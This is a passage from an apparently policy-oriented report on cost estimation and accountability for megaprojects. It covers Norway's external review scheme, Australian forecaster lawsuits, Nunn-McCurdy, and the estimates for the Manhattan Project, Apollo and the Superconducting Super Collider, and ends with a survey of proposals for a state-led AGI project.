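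The size of the uplift depends on the type of project and how far its plans have advanced. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier wrote in 2018, the transport department set uplifts for rail construction costs at five stages of planning. The uplift was 66 percent when planners first defined a project, then 50, 40 and 18 percent, and finally 6 percent as they developed the detailed design. In the last two stages, planners also had to add the average result of their own risk analysis.

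## Norway's outside reviews and Australia's lawsuits against forecasters

In Edinburgh, tie calculated its own risk allowance and persuaded council officials not to hire experienced consultants to check it. Norway requires outside reviews of most large state projects. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to review a project's cost estimate before parliament sets the budget, and since 2005 they have also had to review the choice of project.

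Norway introduced the scheme after a series of cost overruns in the 1990s. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, blames the road overruns of that period partly on poor planning, local political pressure and decisions based on underdeveloped ideas. The current rules, set out in the finance ministry's circular *Statens prosjektmodell* (Finansdepartementet, 2025), cover state projects expected to cost more than NOK 1 billion (roughly $100 million), or NOK 300 million for digital projects.

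### Two gates

The concept gate comes before the cabinet decides what kind of project to plan. The responsible ministry describes the problem, sets goals and compares at least two fundamentally different solutions with doing nothing. For a fjord crossing, the two solutions might be a bridge and a better ferry service. The reviewers check this study, do their own cost-benefit analysis and rank the options, and the cabinet then chooses.

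The budget gate comes after detailed planning and before the project goes to parliament. The ministry submits a full cost estimate, at least two ways of contracting the work, an updated cost-benefit analysis and a plan for achieving the benefits. The reviewers analyze the cost risks themselves and recommend a budget. The review usually takes two to five months, according to *The quality assurance scheme*, a guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

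The finance ministry can waive the concept gate if a project has no real alternatives, but it cannot waive the budget gate. Some state bodies are outside the scheme. Regional health authorities follow their own rules, and the railway company Bane NOR arranges its own budget reviews.

### Who reviews the estimates and who pays

Ministries must choose a reviewer from the seven groups of consultancies and research institutes that hold a framework agreement for the reviews. The finance ministry commissions each review jointly with the ministry responsible for the project. The project's ministry is financially responsible for the contract, according to NTNU's *Dagens ordning*.

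The tender notice in TED (2023), the European Union's procurement journal, valued the agreement at NOK 400 million for 2023 to 2027. Groom and Armendariz (2021), in *Managing Megaprojects*, reported that the reviewers handled about 20 projects a year. At that rate, each review would cost around NOK 5 million, or 0.5 percent of the cost of a NOK 1 billion project.

Reviewers must be impartial and cannot review their own work, according to slides for bidders on the Norwegian government's website (regjeringen.no, 2023). The rules do not generally bar reviewers from working on later stages of a project, so they might still hope for business from the promoter. But the finance ministry is also a client on every review, and it gains little from a low estimate. A British consultant hired by a promoter usually has no second client like this.

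### How parliament sets the budget

The budget comes from a probability distribution of costs, which analysts produce with the kind of risk analysis that tie used in Edinburgh. The project has a 50 percent chance of staying within the P50 amount and an 85 percent chance of staying within the P85 amount.

Suppose a road has a P50 of NOK 2.0 billion and a P85 of NOK 2.4 billion, and its planners have listed NOK 100 million of features they could drop if money ran short. Parliament would normally approve the P85 minus the value of those features, or NOK 2.3 billion. The road agency would be expected to build the road for NOK 2.0 billion and would need permission to use the other NOK 300 million. This arrangement partly addresses the worry that managers spend an allowance because it is there.

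Norway's main safeguard is that outsiders repeat the risk analysis. They do not have to base it on the record of similar finished projects, so they could still overlook the same risks as the promoter.

### Results since 2000

The finance ministry funds a research programme called Concept, at NTNU, to study the scheme. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) covers 111 projects and finds that their final costs averaged 5 percent below the budget parliament had set. Three in four came in under budget. But projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their budget and their deadline.

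A budget near P85 should produce an average underspend even if the estimates are no better than before, so comparing final costs with P50 is a stricter test of the estimates. Among 94 projects that Klakegg describes, final costs averaged 4.4 percent above P50, and 41 percent of projects cost less than P50. If the estimates were unbiased, that share should be about half, but chance could explain the difference.

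The high estimates seem to have been slightly too low. If they had been accurate, about 85 percent of projects would have stayed within P85, and somewhat fewer within the actual budget, which was lower because of the list of possible cuts. In Klakegg's figures, 74 percent stayed within budget. Chance alone would seldom push the share below about 78 percent in a sample of 94, so the reviewers probably underestimated the risk of very large overruns. Britain could check its uplifts in the same way.

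These overruns are far smaller than the 27.6 percent average in Flyvbjerg's 2002 study, but outside review may not be the only reason. Norway's road authority began using probability distributions in its cost estimates in the mid-1990s, before the reviews began. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), a study of 96 projects, credits the combination of better estimating methods and outside review.

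Researchers have checked benefits less thoroughly than costs, and reviewers do not set benefit targets that agencies need permission to miss. By late 2025 Concept had evaluated 45 projects in operation, according to NTNU's *Nytt fra Concept* (2025). It assessed whether each project met its goals, was worth its cost and kept to its budget. It found that users generally benefited, but that the link between project and benefit could be weak and that agencies did little to follow up on their goals.

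The government also rejects few projects at the concept gate. Of the 65 that had gone through it by March 2015, 79 percent proceeded to detailed planning, according to Groom and Armendariz. The government chose to do nothing in 6 percent of cases, and sent back, shelved or withdrew the rest. *Up-Front Governance of Major Public Investment Projects*, a thesis on the scheme, found that the government did not follow the reviewers' advice on value for money on many projects. Ministers may have good reasons for this, but it means that projects can win approval without a favourable cost-benefit analysis.

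### Costs that grow before the budget is set

The good results cover only changes in cost after parliament sets the budget. In *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, Welde, Aass and Haaskjold summarise previous Norwegian studies that measured costs from an earlier point.

| Projects | Period | Cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 state projects | First estimate, often informal, to parliament's decision | 70% to 1,300% |
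| 27 state projects | Start of the project to the budget gate | about 200% on average |
| The same 27 projects | Concept gate to budget gate | 43% on average |
| 15 roads | First mention in parliament to final cost | 53% on average |
| 31 roads | Agency's approved target to final cost | 1% on average |

If a project estimated at 100 at the concept gate followed the averages, its estimate would rise to 143 by the budget gate and its final cost would be about 149. Researchers would record an overrun of 4 percent, measured from the budget gate, although the cabinet had chosen the project on an estimate a third below the final cost.

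The growth varied widely even among projects that had passed both gates. Menon Economics, a consultancy, examined four state buildings and found that expected costs had risen by 30 percent for the public health institute, 46 percent for the national archives and 54 percent for the National Museum. The cost of Campus Ås, a university site, rose by 138 percent, or more than NOK 3 billion. The causes included larger floor areas, higher standards and estimates that were too low from the start. According to Welde and colleagues, Norway's national audit office found in 2021 that Bane NOR's estimates for railways between cities had risen by nearly 43 percent since the concept gate.

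In 2017 the government began setting a cost target for the detailed planning stage, normally at P50. Planners must also log each change that affects the cost and who approved it. Welde and colleagues studied 20 projects under these rules and found that estimates at the end of planning averaged only 3 percent above the target. In a separate sample of 12 projects, costs fell by an average of 3 percent between the two gates, though planners had reduced the scope of several.

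According to the logs, new requirements from outside accounted for very little of the change in costs. Most increases came from what the planners called maturing, which meant working out in detail what the project needed. This fits Flyvbjerg's view that early plans leave out things that builders will have to add, but it does not show whether anyone left them out on purpose.

The new target solves only part of the problem, because the government sets it some time after choosing the concept, and any cost growth in between does not count against it. Welde and colleagues also had no data on benefits, so they could not tell whether planners had met the target by finding cheaper designs or by building something less useful. Some interviewees worried that the attention to construction costs left users worse off.

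### Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel

Norway tries to catch bad forecasts before anyone spends money on the project, while investors in Australia have sued forecasters after losing money. The best-known case concerns Clem7, a toll-road tunnel under the river in Brisbane that opened in March 2010.

A private company, RiverCity Motorway, financed the tunnel with about A$700 million raised from investors in 2006 and additional bank loans. Its offer document contained a traffic forecast by Maunsell, an engineering consultancy that later became AECOM Australia. Maunsell predicted about 60,000 vehicles a day soon after opening and around 100,000 some 18 months later. Once drivers had to pay the toll, fewer than 30,000 a day used the tunnel. RiverCity went into receivership in February 2011.

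In 2012 investors brought a class action against AECOM Australia for about A$150 million, arguing that the forecast had been misleading. The project company's receivers sued separately for more than A$1 billion. AECOM settled both cases in 2015 for about A$280 million, of which A$121 million went to the class action. No court ruled on whether the forecast was misleading, so the settlement does not prove that anyone lied or was even careless.

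*Why do the worst infrastructure projects get built?*, a 2011 post on the blog Melbourne Urbanist, lists Sydney's Lane Cove and Cross City tunnels as disappointments alongside Clem7. Investors in the Lane Cove Tunnel sued its forecasters and settled. Brisbane's Airport Link tunnel opened in 2012 and failed financially the next year. Its receivers sued Arup, the consultancy that had reviewed Edinburgh's Line 2, over the traffic forecast.

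These failures do not necessarily conflict with Flyvbjerg's finding that road traffic forecasts are roughly accurate on average, because most roads in his sample did not have to attract private investors. Companies usually bid against each other for the right to build a toll road, and the bidder that expects the most traffic can offer the government the best terms. The winner is therefore prone to have overestimated traffic, a problem known as the winner's curse.

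### Why investors can sue and taxpayers usually cannot

Under Australian law, investors can sue if they lose money because of a misleading statement in an offer document. A forecast counts as misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it, so investors do not have to prove that the forecaster meant to deceive them. They can also show what they paid and what they lost, and a law firm can combine hundreds of small claims into one large enough to be worth pursuing.

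Taxpayers don't buy anything based on a forecast. Each loses a small amount, and courts rarely allow citizens to sue over public spending in general. The government could sue its consultants for breach of contract, but it would have to show that it relied on their forecast. That is hard to show if ministers had already promised the project or asked for a favourable number. Suing would also draw attention to the government's own mistake.

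It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits made forecasts more accurate, because they also changed who took the risk. After the failures, investors were reluctant to finance new toll roads on the basis of a traffic forecast. New South Wales began building WestConnex, a network of motorways in Sydney, with public money. It sold a majority stake in 2018, when drivers were already paying tolls on part of the network and investors could look at real traffic there. Until then, taxpayers carried the risk, and they had less power to sue if the early forecasts were wrong.

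### The argument over penalties

Flyvbjerg argued in 2009 that firing forecasters might let them off "too easily". He thought some forecasts were so misleading that governments should consider suing the people responsible, and perhaps sending a few to prison. He would reserve criminal penalties for those who "consistently and foreseeably produce deceptive forecasts". He also wanted forecasters and their employers to pay part of any overrun or benefit shortfall that resulted from misrepresentation or bias.

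Flyvbjerg argues that better methods will not help while promoters lose nothing by giving low estimates. Doctors and lawyers face penalties for malpractice, and he thinks people who plan projects worth billions should too. He cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that allows up to 20 years in prison for knowingly falsifying records to obstruct the work of government. A prosecutor who used it against a forecaster would have to prove that the forecaster knew the figures were false.

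Such proof is rare, as Flyvbjerg accepts. People who have falsified an estimate are unlikely to admit it to researchers or a court. Few forecasters leave a record like the email from Edinburgh's risk manager about his spreadsheet, and an overrun alone does not prove intent. The Australian standard of reasonable grounds is easier to apply, because a court can ask whether the forecaster compared the project with similar ones, checked the assumptions and disclosed the range of possible results.

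Penalties based only on results would punish many honest forecasters. Suppose three companies bid for the same toll road, each with an honest traffic forecast that is right on average and has a standard deviation of 30 percent. A forecaster is liable if traffic is more than 20 percent below the forecast. With only one bidder, the forecaster would have a 20 percent chance of being liable. If the highest of the three forecasts wins the contract, the winning forecaster's chance rises to 49 percent.

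To reduce that chance to 5 percent, all three forecasters would have to lower their figures by about 39 percent of the true traffic. The winning forecast would then be 13 percent too low on average instead of 25 percent too high, which would be better for investors in that road. But the same caution about a road without rival bidders would make it look much worse than it was, and the government might reject a road worth building. Careful consultancies might also stop making forecasts, leaving the work to firms with little to lose.

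Suing consultants may also miss the people with the strongest motive to skew forecasts, since consultants in Britain and America have described requests or pressure from their clients. If only the consultant is liable, a promoter can look for another who will accept the risk for a higher fee. A law that held promoters liable for the instructions they gave would be fairer, but someone would have to record those instructions.

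Flyvbjerg also proposed that private investors supply at least a third of a project's money without a government guarantee. He expected them to check the forecasts because they could lose their own money. But the Channel Tunnel and Clem7 both relied on private investors who accepted forecasts that were far too high. Private money protected taxpayers from much of the loss but did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because small shareholders cannot easily check a traffic model, while the banks and builders who arrange a project may earn fees even if it fails.

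### Nunn-McCurdy and the Sentinel missile

American weapons programmes face a different kind of penalty, which applies to the programme regardless of anyone's intentions. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress first passed in 1982, the Defense Department must report programmes whose cost per weapon rises past set thresholds. The table shows the thresholds as of 2024, which exclude inflation.

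| Type of breach | Increase over current baseline | Increase over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Congress added the thresholds for the original baseline in 2006, because the department could otherwise avoid a breach by adopting a new, higher baseline. After a significant breach, the department must notify Congress. After a critical one, it must cancel the programme unless the defence secretary certifies that:

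- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the need;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

The Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, had a critical cost breach in January 2024. The Air Force first reported a cost increase of at least 37 percent. By July the Defense Department's estimate for a modified programme was $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate of $77.7 billion. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and command centres, not the missile. William LaPlante, the official in charge of weapons buying, said the department had not known enough about these ground works in 2020 to estimate their cost well. In 2025 the Air Force concluded that it would have to dig mostly new silos,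 although it had planned to reuse the old ones.

The department certified the Sentinel anyway. It withdrew the 2020 approval to begin full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. Officials had considered alternatives but decided that none would meet the military's requirements at a lower cost. They may have been right, but they worked for the department that wanted the missile. Most programmes with critical breaches survive, though the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was cancelled in 2008.

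The law forces officials to reconsider a programme at a fixed point. Britain had no such rule for ministers as HS2's costs rose. The law also makes a large overrun hard to hide. However, its baseline dates from the start of full development, so it excludes earlier cost growth, much as Norway's budget figures exclude growth before parliament's decision. It also imposes no penalty on whoever produced the original estimate. A promoter who expects the department to certify the programme after a breach can still gain by starting with a low figure.

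## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Superconducting Super Collider: what was promised at approval

The United States had been building land-based nuclear missiles for about sixty years when it approved the Sentinel, and the cost estimate was still far too low. Engineers had even less to go on for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two programmes that advocates of a state-led AGI project want to follow, because nobody had attempted anything similar. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, had more precedent because physicists had been building smaller accelerators for decades, but its estimated cost had still doubled by the time Congress cancelled it in 1993.

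### Estimates for an untried weapon

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that British scientists thought an atomic bomb was feasible. He discussed the likely cost of building one and how long it would take, and emphasised the uncertainty, according to OSTI's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, a US government history. Roosevelt asked him to find out whether the country could build a bomb and at what cost, but not to begin production without further permission.

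The figures that followed covered different things, so they are not successive estimates of the same project.

| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | $50m to $100m | Separating the uranium for a bomb |
| December 1941 | $4m to $5m | Basic physics, engineering plans and pilot plants |
| September 1942 | under $100m | The whole project, as its new director understood it |
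| December 1942 | about $400m | The whole project, including running the plants |
| February 1945 | $1.2bn | Spending so far |
| December 1946 | $2.19bn | Spending so far |

The first figure came from a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee thought a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. With a fifty-fold range, any cost estimate for the plants was little more than a guess. The second figure was Bush's, and it did not cover full-scale construction, according to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the government published in August 1945.

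General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week*, he recalled that nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million. A superior assured him that the basic research was done and that he only had to finish the designs, build some plants and organise people to run them.

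Three months later Bush sent the government's leaders a much higher estimate, around $400 million, in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). About $280 million was for four types of plant, and the rest was for raw materials, operation and other work needed to make a usable bomb. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. By the end of 1946 the government had spent five and a half times the estimate. Consumer prices rose by only about a tenth between 1942 and 1945, so inflation explains little of the difference. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, or roughly $40 billion today.

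Bush explained why his figure had risen since his previous report in June. Scientists had expected in June that a bomb would need 5 to 10 kilograms of explosive material. By December they thought nothing below about 15 kilograms would explode and an efficient bomb needed 25, so the plants had to be larger. Bush had also hoped in June to cut four methods of making the material to one or two within six months, but three remained, and he did not think it safe to drop another.

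The engineers who reviewed the electromagnetic method, one of the three, calculated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would need at least 22,000 separation units, and doubted that this was practical. Bush's committee allowed $10 million for a small plant and warned that it would probably have to expand. The Army eventually spent several hundred million dollars on the method.

The December forecast of the date was much more accurate than the forecast of the cost. In June, Bush had expected a bomb by early 1944, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. In December his committee saw an extremely small chance of starting production by June 1944, a somewhat better chance by January 1945 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. The government had in effect paid to keep to the schedule by building several kinds of plant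 at once, before it knew which would work. The bomb still came two months too late for use against Germany, whose own bomb project had prompted the American one.

### Whether Bush misled Roosevelt

Bush had little reason to understate the cost. Roosevelt already wanted the bomb and feared that Germany would build one first, and no other project was competing for the money. Bush also presented the higher estimate before the decision to build. A promoter trying to trap the president would have withheld it until construction was under way. Bush warned that nobody could work out the amount "even approximately", because of "the many completely unknown factors".

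The June estimate was honest but too optimistic, because it relied on the hope that most of the competing methods would soon prove unnecessary. In December, Bush gave Roosevelt several possible dates and an idea of how likely each was, but only one cost. A range of costs would have prepared Roosevelt better, though it might not have changed his decision, since he kept supporting the project as the bill grew.

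Four engineers reviewed the Manhattan Project before Roosevelt approved it. They were not complete outsiders, because three of them worked for DuPont, the chemical company that was about to take on the plutonium plant. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar for its work on the plant, so it had little to gain from a low estimate. The reviewers' main difficulty was estimating the cost of factories for processes that nobody had yet run on an industrial scale.

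### How Congress paid without knowing

Congress never had the chance to judge the estimate. At first the Army used money that Congress had already approved for other purposes. Bush told Roosevelt that defending a request before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy.

By 1944 the project needed new money. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, took Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see the three most senior members of the House of Representatives. The House leaders agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items, and most other members knew nothing about the project. Four senators also learned of it. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, names all seven legislators and quotes Groves's account of the arrangement.

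The administration hid $800 million for the Manhattan Project in the 1944 military budget under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she read the debates in both houses and found nobody who had asked about it. Millard Tydings, a senator at the time, later recalled that Marshall had once asked a committee for a billion dollars without explaining why, and that its members wanted to know whether that would be enough.

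The administration therefore misled most of Congress, but more about the purpose of the money than the amount. Officials who could hide the purpose did not need to make the amount look small, so they lacked the usual motive for strategic misrepresentation. They also did not face the usual check on an optimistic estimate.

A few legislators became suspicious. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in the war effort, began an inquiry but dropped it at Stimson's request. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. On 25 February, Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, told him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Engel would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson also reported rumours of great waste and growing impatience in Congress. By then about 120,000 people were working on the project.

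Patterson had met Engel and two of his colleagues the day before. He told them he did not know the nature of the project, but that Bush and other distinguished people supported it and some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. That might have settled the rumours of waste, but it would not have told Engel how much more the project would cost or whether it was likely to work.

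### Byrnes's warning

On 3 March, six days after Patterson's memo, James Byrnes warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that nobody could yet guarantee a bomb. Byrnes directed the Office of War Mobilization, which oversaw the project, according to the Nuclear Museum. He wrote that Congress had cooperated in secret hearings and might continue to do so during the war, but that he expected relentless investigation and criticism afterwards if the project failed.

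Byrnes admitted that he knew little about the project except that eminent scientists supported it. This did not reassure him, because even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit that it has failed. He proposed a review by scientists who had no part in the work. Norway now requires a similar outside review for its large state projects, but Byrnes proposed his when most of the money had already been spent.

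His memo suggests that the people in charge expected to answer for the money eventually. But they stood to suffer only if the bomb failed, and going five times over the estimate did them little harm once it had worked. Engel and several colleagues visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt's death in April. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

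### James Webb raises the estimate for Apollo

NASA's estimate for landing people on the Moon was much closer to the final cost, largely because the agency's administrator, James Webb, distrusted his staff's figures. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* summarises the story from Piers Bizony's biography of Webb. In 1961 the staff first estimated $10 billion. Webb objected that they had assumed that "everything's going to work every time", and they returned with $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost upwards of $20 billion. When colleagues asked where that number came from, he said he had put an "administrator's discount" on theirs.

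Webb's objection would also have applied to Bush's June 1942 estimate, which assumed that one or two methods would be enough. Webb had good reason to expect trouble, because in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight.

The best recent figures for Apollo's final cost come from Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. He rebuilt the accounts from NASA's original budget documents. In an old file, he found notes from a meeting that NASA had called to agree on what the programme had cost. The notes described the data as "extremely sketchy" (Dreier, 2019, *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*).

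NASA's official total for Apollo was $25.4 billion. Dreier (2020), in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*, objected that it omitted the costs of major parts such as the lunar module and the Saturn V rocket. A single sum also could not be adjusted properly for inflation, which varied from year to year. Dreier's own total, $25.8 billion, is only slightly higher, so NASA's figure probably included those costs without itemizing them. In 2024 prices, Dreier puts Apollo at $298.2 billion, or $326 billion with the robotic probes and Gemini flights that prepared for it.

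| Estimate in 1961 | Amount | Overrun on that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's first figure | $10bn | 158% |
| Staff's second figure | $13bn | 98% |
| Webb's figure | $20bn | 29% |

These overruns include inflation, so they were somewhat smaller in real terms. The comparison is also inexact because Kennedy had promised one landing and the total paid for six, although NASA had planned three more that it cancelled.

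Webb had no record of similar projects to consult and seems to have chosen his number by instinct, but it was close to what a formal correction would have given. Adding the 66 percent that the British Treasury later recommended for unusual engineering projects would have raised the staff's estimate from $13 billion to $21.6 billion.

Webb recalled a wider range in a White House conversation in late 1962, transcribed in Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*. He reminded Kennedy that he had first told Congress "between twenty and forty billion dollars". He had an interest in saying so, because Apollo was already running over its annual budget. According to NASA, its offices had found in May 1962 that they needed $425 million more than the White House had requested for the coming year. North American Aviation had also greatly increased its estimate for the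 main spacecraft after winning the contract. Apollo's costs still grew, but Webb's allowance covered the increase.

### What made a high estimate possible

A high estimate might have ended the project. On 14 April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, Webb told Kennedy it would cost more than $20 billion. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Kennedy thought the price too high and postponed his decision. The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed within days, and he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson how the country could catch up with the Soviets in space.

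Events had made the Moon landing attractive even at Webb's price. Kennedy wanted a goal in space that the United States could reach before the Soviet Union, and few alternatives were as dramatic. Congress eagerly approved the first funding. A city competing for a railway grant would probably have lost it to another city if it had doubled its cost forecast.

Webb had his own reasons to prefer a high figure. He was going to run the programme for years, so he could not leave an overrun to a successor as easily as a minister with a four-year term could. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes his fear that the sense of crisis would pass and Congress would lose interest. He tried, with little success, to commit Congress and the president to long-term support. It made sense for him to state the full cost while they were still willing to pay it.

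The United States was exceptionally willing to pay for Apollo, which it funded "like a race it had to win" (Dreier, 2026). Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* estimates that the country spent about $290 billion in 2025 prices up to the first landing. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, is expected to have spent about $105 billion by its own first landing.

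### The Super Collider's rising cost

The Superconducting Super Collider was not part of such a race. Physicists wanted to send beams of protons around an underground ring about 87 kilometres long and study the collisions. The Reagan administration proposed to build it in eight or nine years. In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that it would cost $5.3 billion.

Legislators had reason to question the cost estimate from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Superconducting Super Collider* (1987) discussed the estimate's accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) included an appendix on cost increases in the department's earlier accelerators. Congress therefore had an outside view, which Roosevelt and Kennedy had lacked.

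In 1989, shortly after President George H. W. Bush signed the bill that funded the collider for the next year, the Washington Post reported technical problems that could raise its cost by 30 percent. In January 1991 the Department of Energy raised its estimate to $8.25 billion and promised to finish in 1999. By May 1993 the cost had passed $11 billion, according to *Federal Research* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

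The auditors objected to how the department presented the costs as well as to their size. GAO testified in June 1993 that the $8.25 billion left out $1.2 billion that the department expected others to pay. This might fairly show the cost to the federal government, provided the others did pay, but it understates the collider's total cost, which is the figure to compare with its benefits.

The main contractor also claimed savings that had probably not occurred. GAO found that the contractor's accounts left out known cost increases large enough to cancel the savings. Design and ordinary construction work was on course to exceed its $1.25 billion budget by $630 million, or 50 percent. Years into the project, the department still lacked a fully working system for tracking costs and progress. The American Institute of Physics' *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) notes that the department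 strongly disputed GAO's criticisms.

Congress caused part of the increase itself. It limited how much the project could spend each year, which stretched out construction and added $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. The following sum shows how the estimate could pass $11 billion even if all the remaining work went as planned:

- The department's estimate was $8.25 billion.
- Costs for others to pay brought it to $9.45 billion.
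- The slower schedule brought it to between $11.05 billion and $11.85 billion.

The contractor had listed possible increases of another $2 billion, and its managers and the department's officials considered at least $600 million of that likely. The project had $843 million left in contingency. The full increases would have used that up and added nearly $1.2 billion more, for a total cost of about $12.2 billion to $13 billion.

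The Super Collider's record fits strategic misrepresentation better than the records of the other two projects do. The Department of Energy had to win money from Congress every year, and leaving out costs made that easier. But the auditors' findings do not establish what the department's officials believed. They may have sincerely expected other countries to contribute, and weak accounting can hide an overrun from managers as well as from Congress.

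### Why sunk costs did not save it

In April 1992, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion for construction of the Superconducting Super Collider, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) predicted that funding would become more likely to continue as the investment grew, even if costs rose. Congress cancelled the collider 18 months later. By then, the country had spent more than $2 billion on it, including a contribution from Texas, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993).

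The remaining cost had risen faster than the spending. In 1992, subtracting the $1.3 billion from the official estimate left about $7 billion to pay. By October 1993, at least $9 billion remained to be paid, although the project had received hundreds of millions of dollars since then. GAO told Congress that more than 80 percent of the work remained, including some of the riskiest parts, such as mass-producing the superconducting magnets.

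Cancelling the collider was also much cheaper than finishing it. The department first warned that cancellation could cost up to $1.1 billion. In March 1994, according to GAO's *Federal Research*, it lowered this estimate to about $568 million, not counting a claim by Texas for its investment. Even at the higher figure, cancelling cost about an eighth as much as finishing. For HS2 in 2026, the proportion was more than four fifths at the midpoints of the official ranges. Under the rule for judging a half-built project, the collider was therefore worth finishing only if its future benefits exceeded about $8 billion.

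Few politicians could be confident of that. The auditors had found that the collider would bring no direct benefits to national security, and most of its construction jobs were in one state. Physicists also had an alternative. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office had examined, among other options, helping the European laboratory CERN build its Large Hadron Collider. CERN did build it, and although it was less powerful than the American collider would have been, physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

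The American Institute of Physics listed rising cost first among the causes of the Superconducting Super Collider's cancellation. Yet the Manhattan Project had gone much further over its estimate and kept its funding. The war made it urgent, and most members of Congress could not vote against it because they did not know about it. The collider's supporters had to defend it in public every year, so each new estimate gave its opponents another chance to stop it.

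### Why remembered successes are a poor guide

The next table converts the costs to today's prices, using consumer price inflation since roughly the midpoint of each project's planned or actual spending. Apollo's cost is lower here than in Dreier's figures because the index he used for space projects has risen faster than consumer prices.

| Project | Estimate at approval | Outcome | Estimate today | Outcome today |
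|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.4bn | $2.19bn | $7bn | $40bn |
| Apollo | $20bn | $25.8bn | $205bn | $255bn |
| Super Collider, if finished | $5.3bn | over $11bn | $12bn | over $23bn |
| Super Collider, as cancelled | $5.3bn | over $2bn | $12bn | $5bn |

The Manhattan Project had the largest overrun, although its leaders had the least need to make it look cheap. The difficulty of the technology probably mattered more than any wish to deceive. Apollo's small overrun depended on a president and a Congress willing to accept a high price. The staff's first estimate for Apollo was further off than the collider's. These cases could support almost any view of how far to trust an estimate for a large state project.

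The two successes also cannot show how often such projects succeed. If governments started ten equally ambitious programmes, and two worked while the public forgot the rest, anyone who knew only those two would conclude that such programmes always work. Adding the Super Collider does not solve this problem, because it is famous for having failed.

A fair test would take every large technology project that a government approved in a given period, including those it later cancelled or kept secret, and compare the results with what officials promised at approval. In 1988, the Congressional Budget Office could look back at earlier projects because the Department of Energy had already built several accelerators. Bush in 1942 and Webb in 1961 had no such record for atomic bombs or Moon landings, and would have had to use a much broader class of first-of-a-kind projects.

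## Proposals for a state-led AGI project: costs, timetables and promised benefits

President Kennedy knew roughly what Apollo would cost before he committed the country to it. Most advocates of a state-led AGI project have asked for a commitment without giving such a figure. The main American proposals either contain no budget or give only a rough total. The most detailed cost calculation comes from two analysts who took no position on whether the government should go ahead.

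### What counts as AGI and as state-led

Unlike a Moon landing, AGI has no agreed test for success. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described it as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system able to do the work of an average accountant or engineer might meet the first half of this description but not the second. Some advocates aim higher. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the company Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) discuss how to build "superintelligence", which they define as AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks.

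The definition of AGI affects both the project's cost and its completion date. Officials could choose an easy test in order to announce success, or a hard one in order to get more money.

Advocates also disagree about what the government would do. The Commission urged Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts, and to give the project priority over other buyers of scarce supplies. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between these companies and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

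Harris and Harris prefer a public-private partnership supervised by the Department of Energy. Most of the energy and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want an open, civilian programme like Apollo, partly because they think a secret military project would lose the public's trust. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

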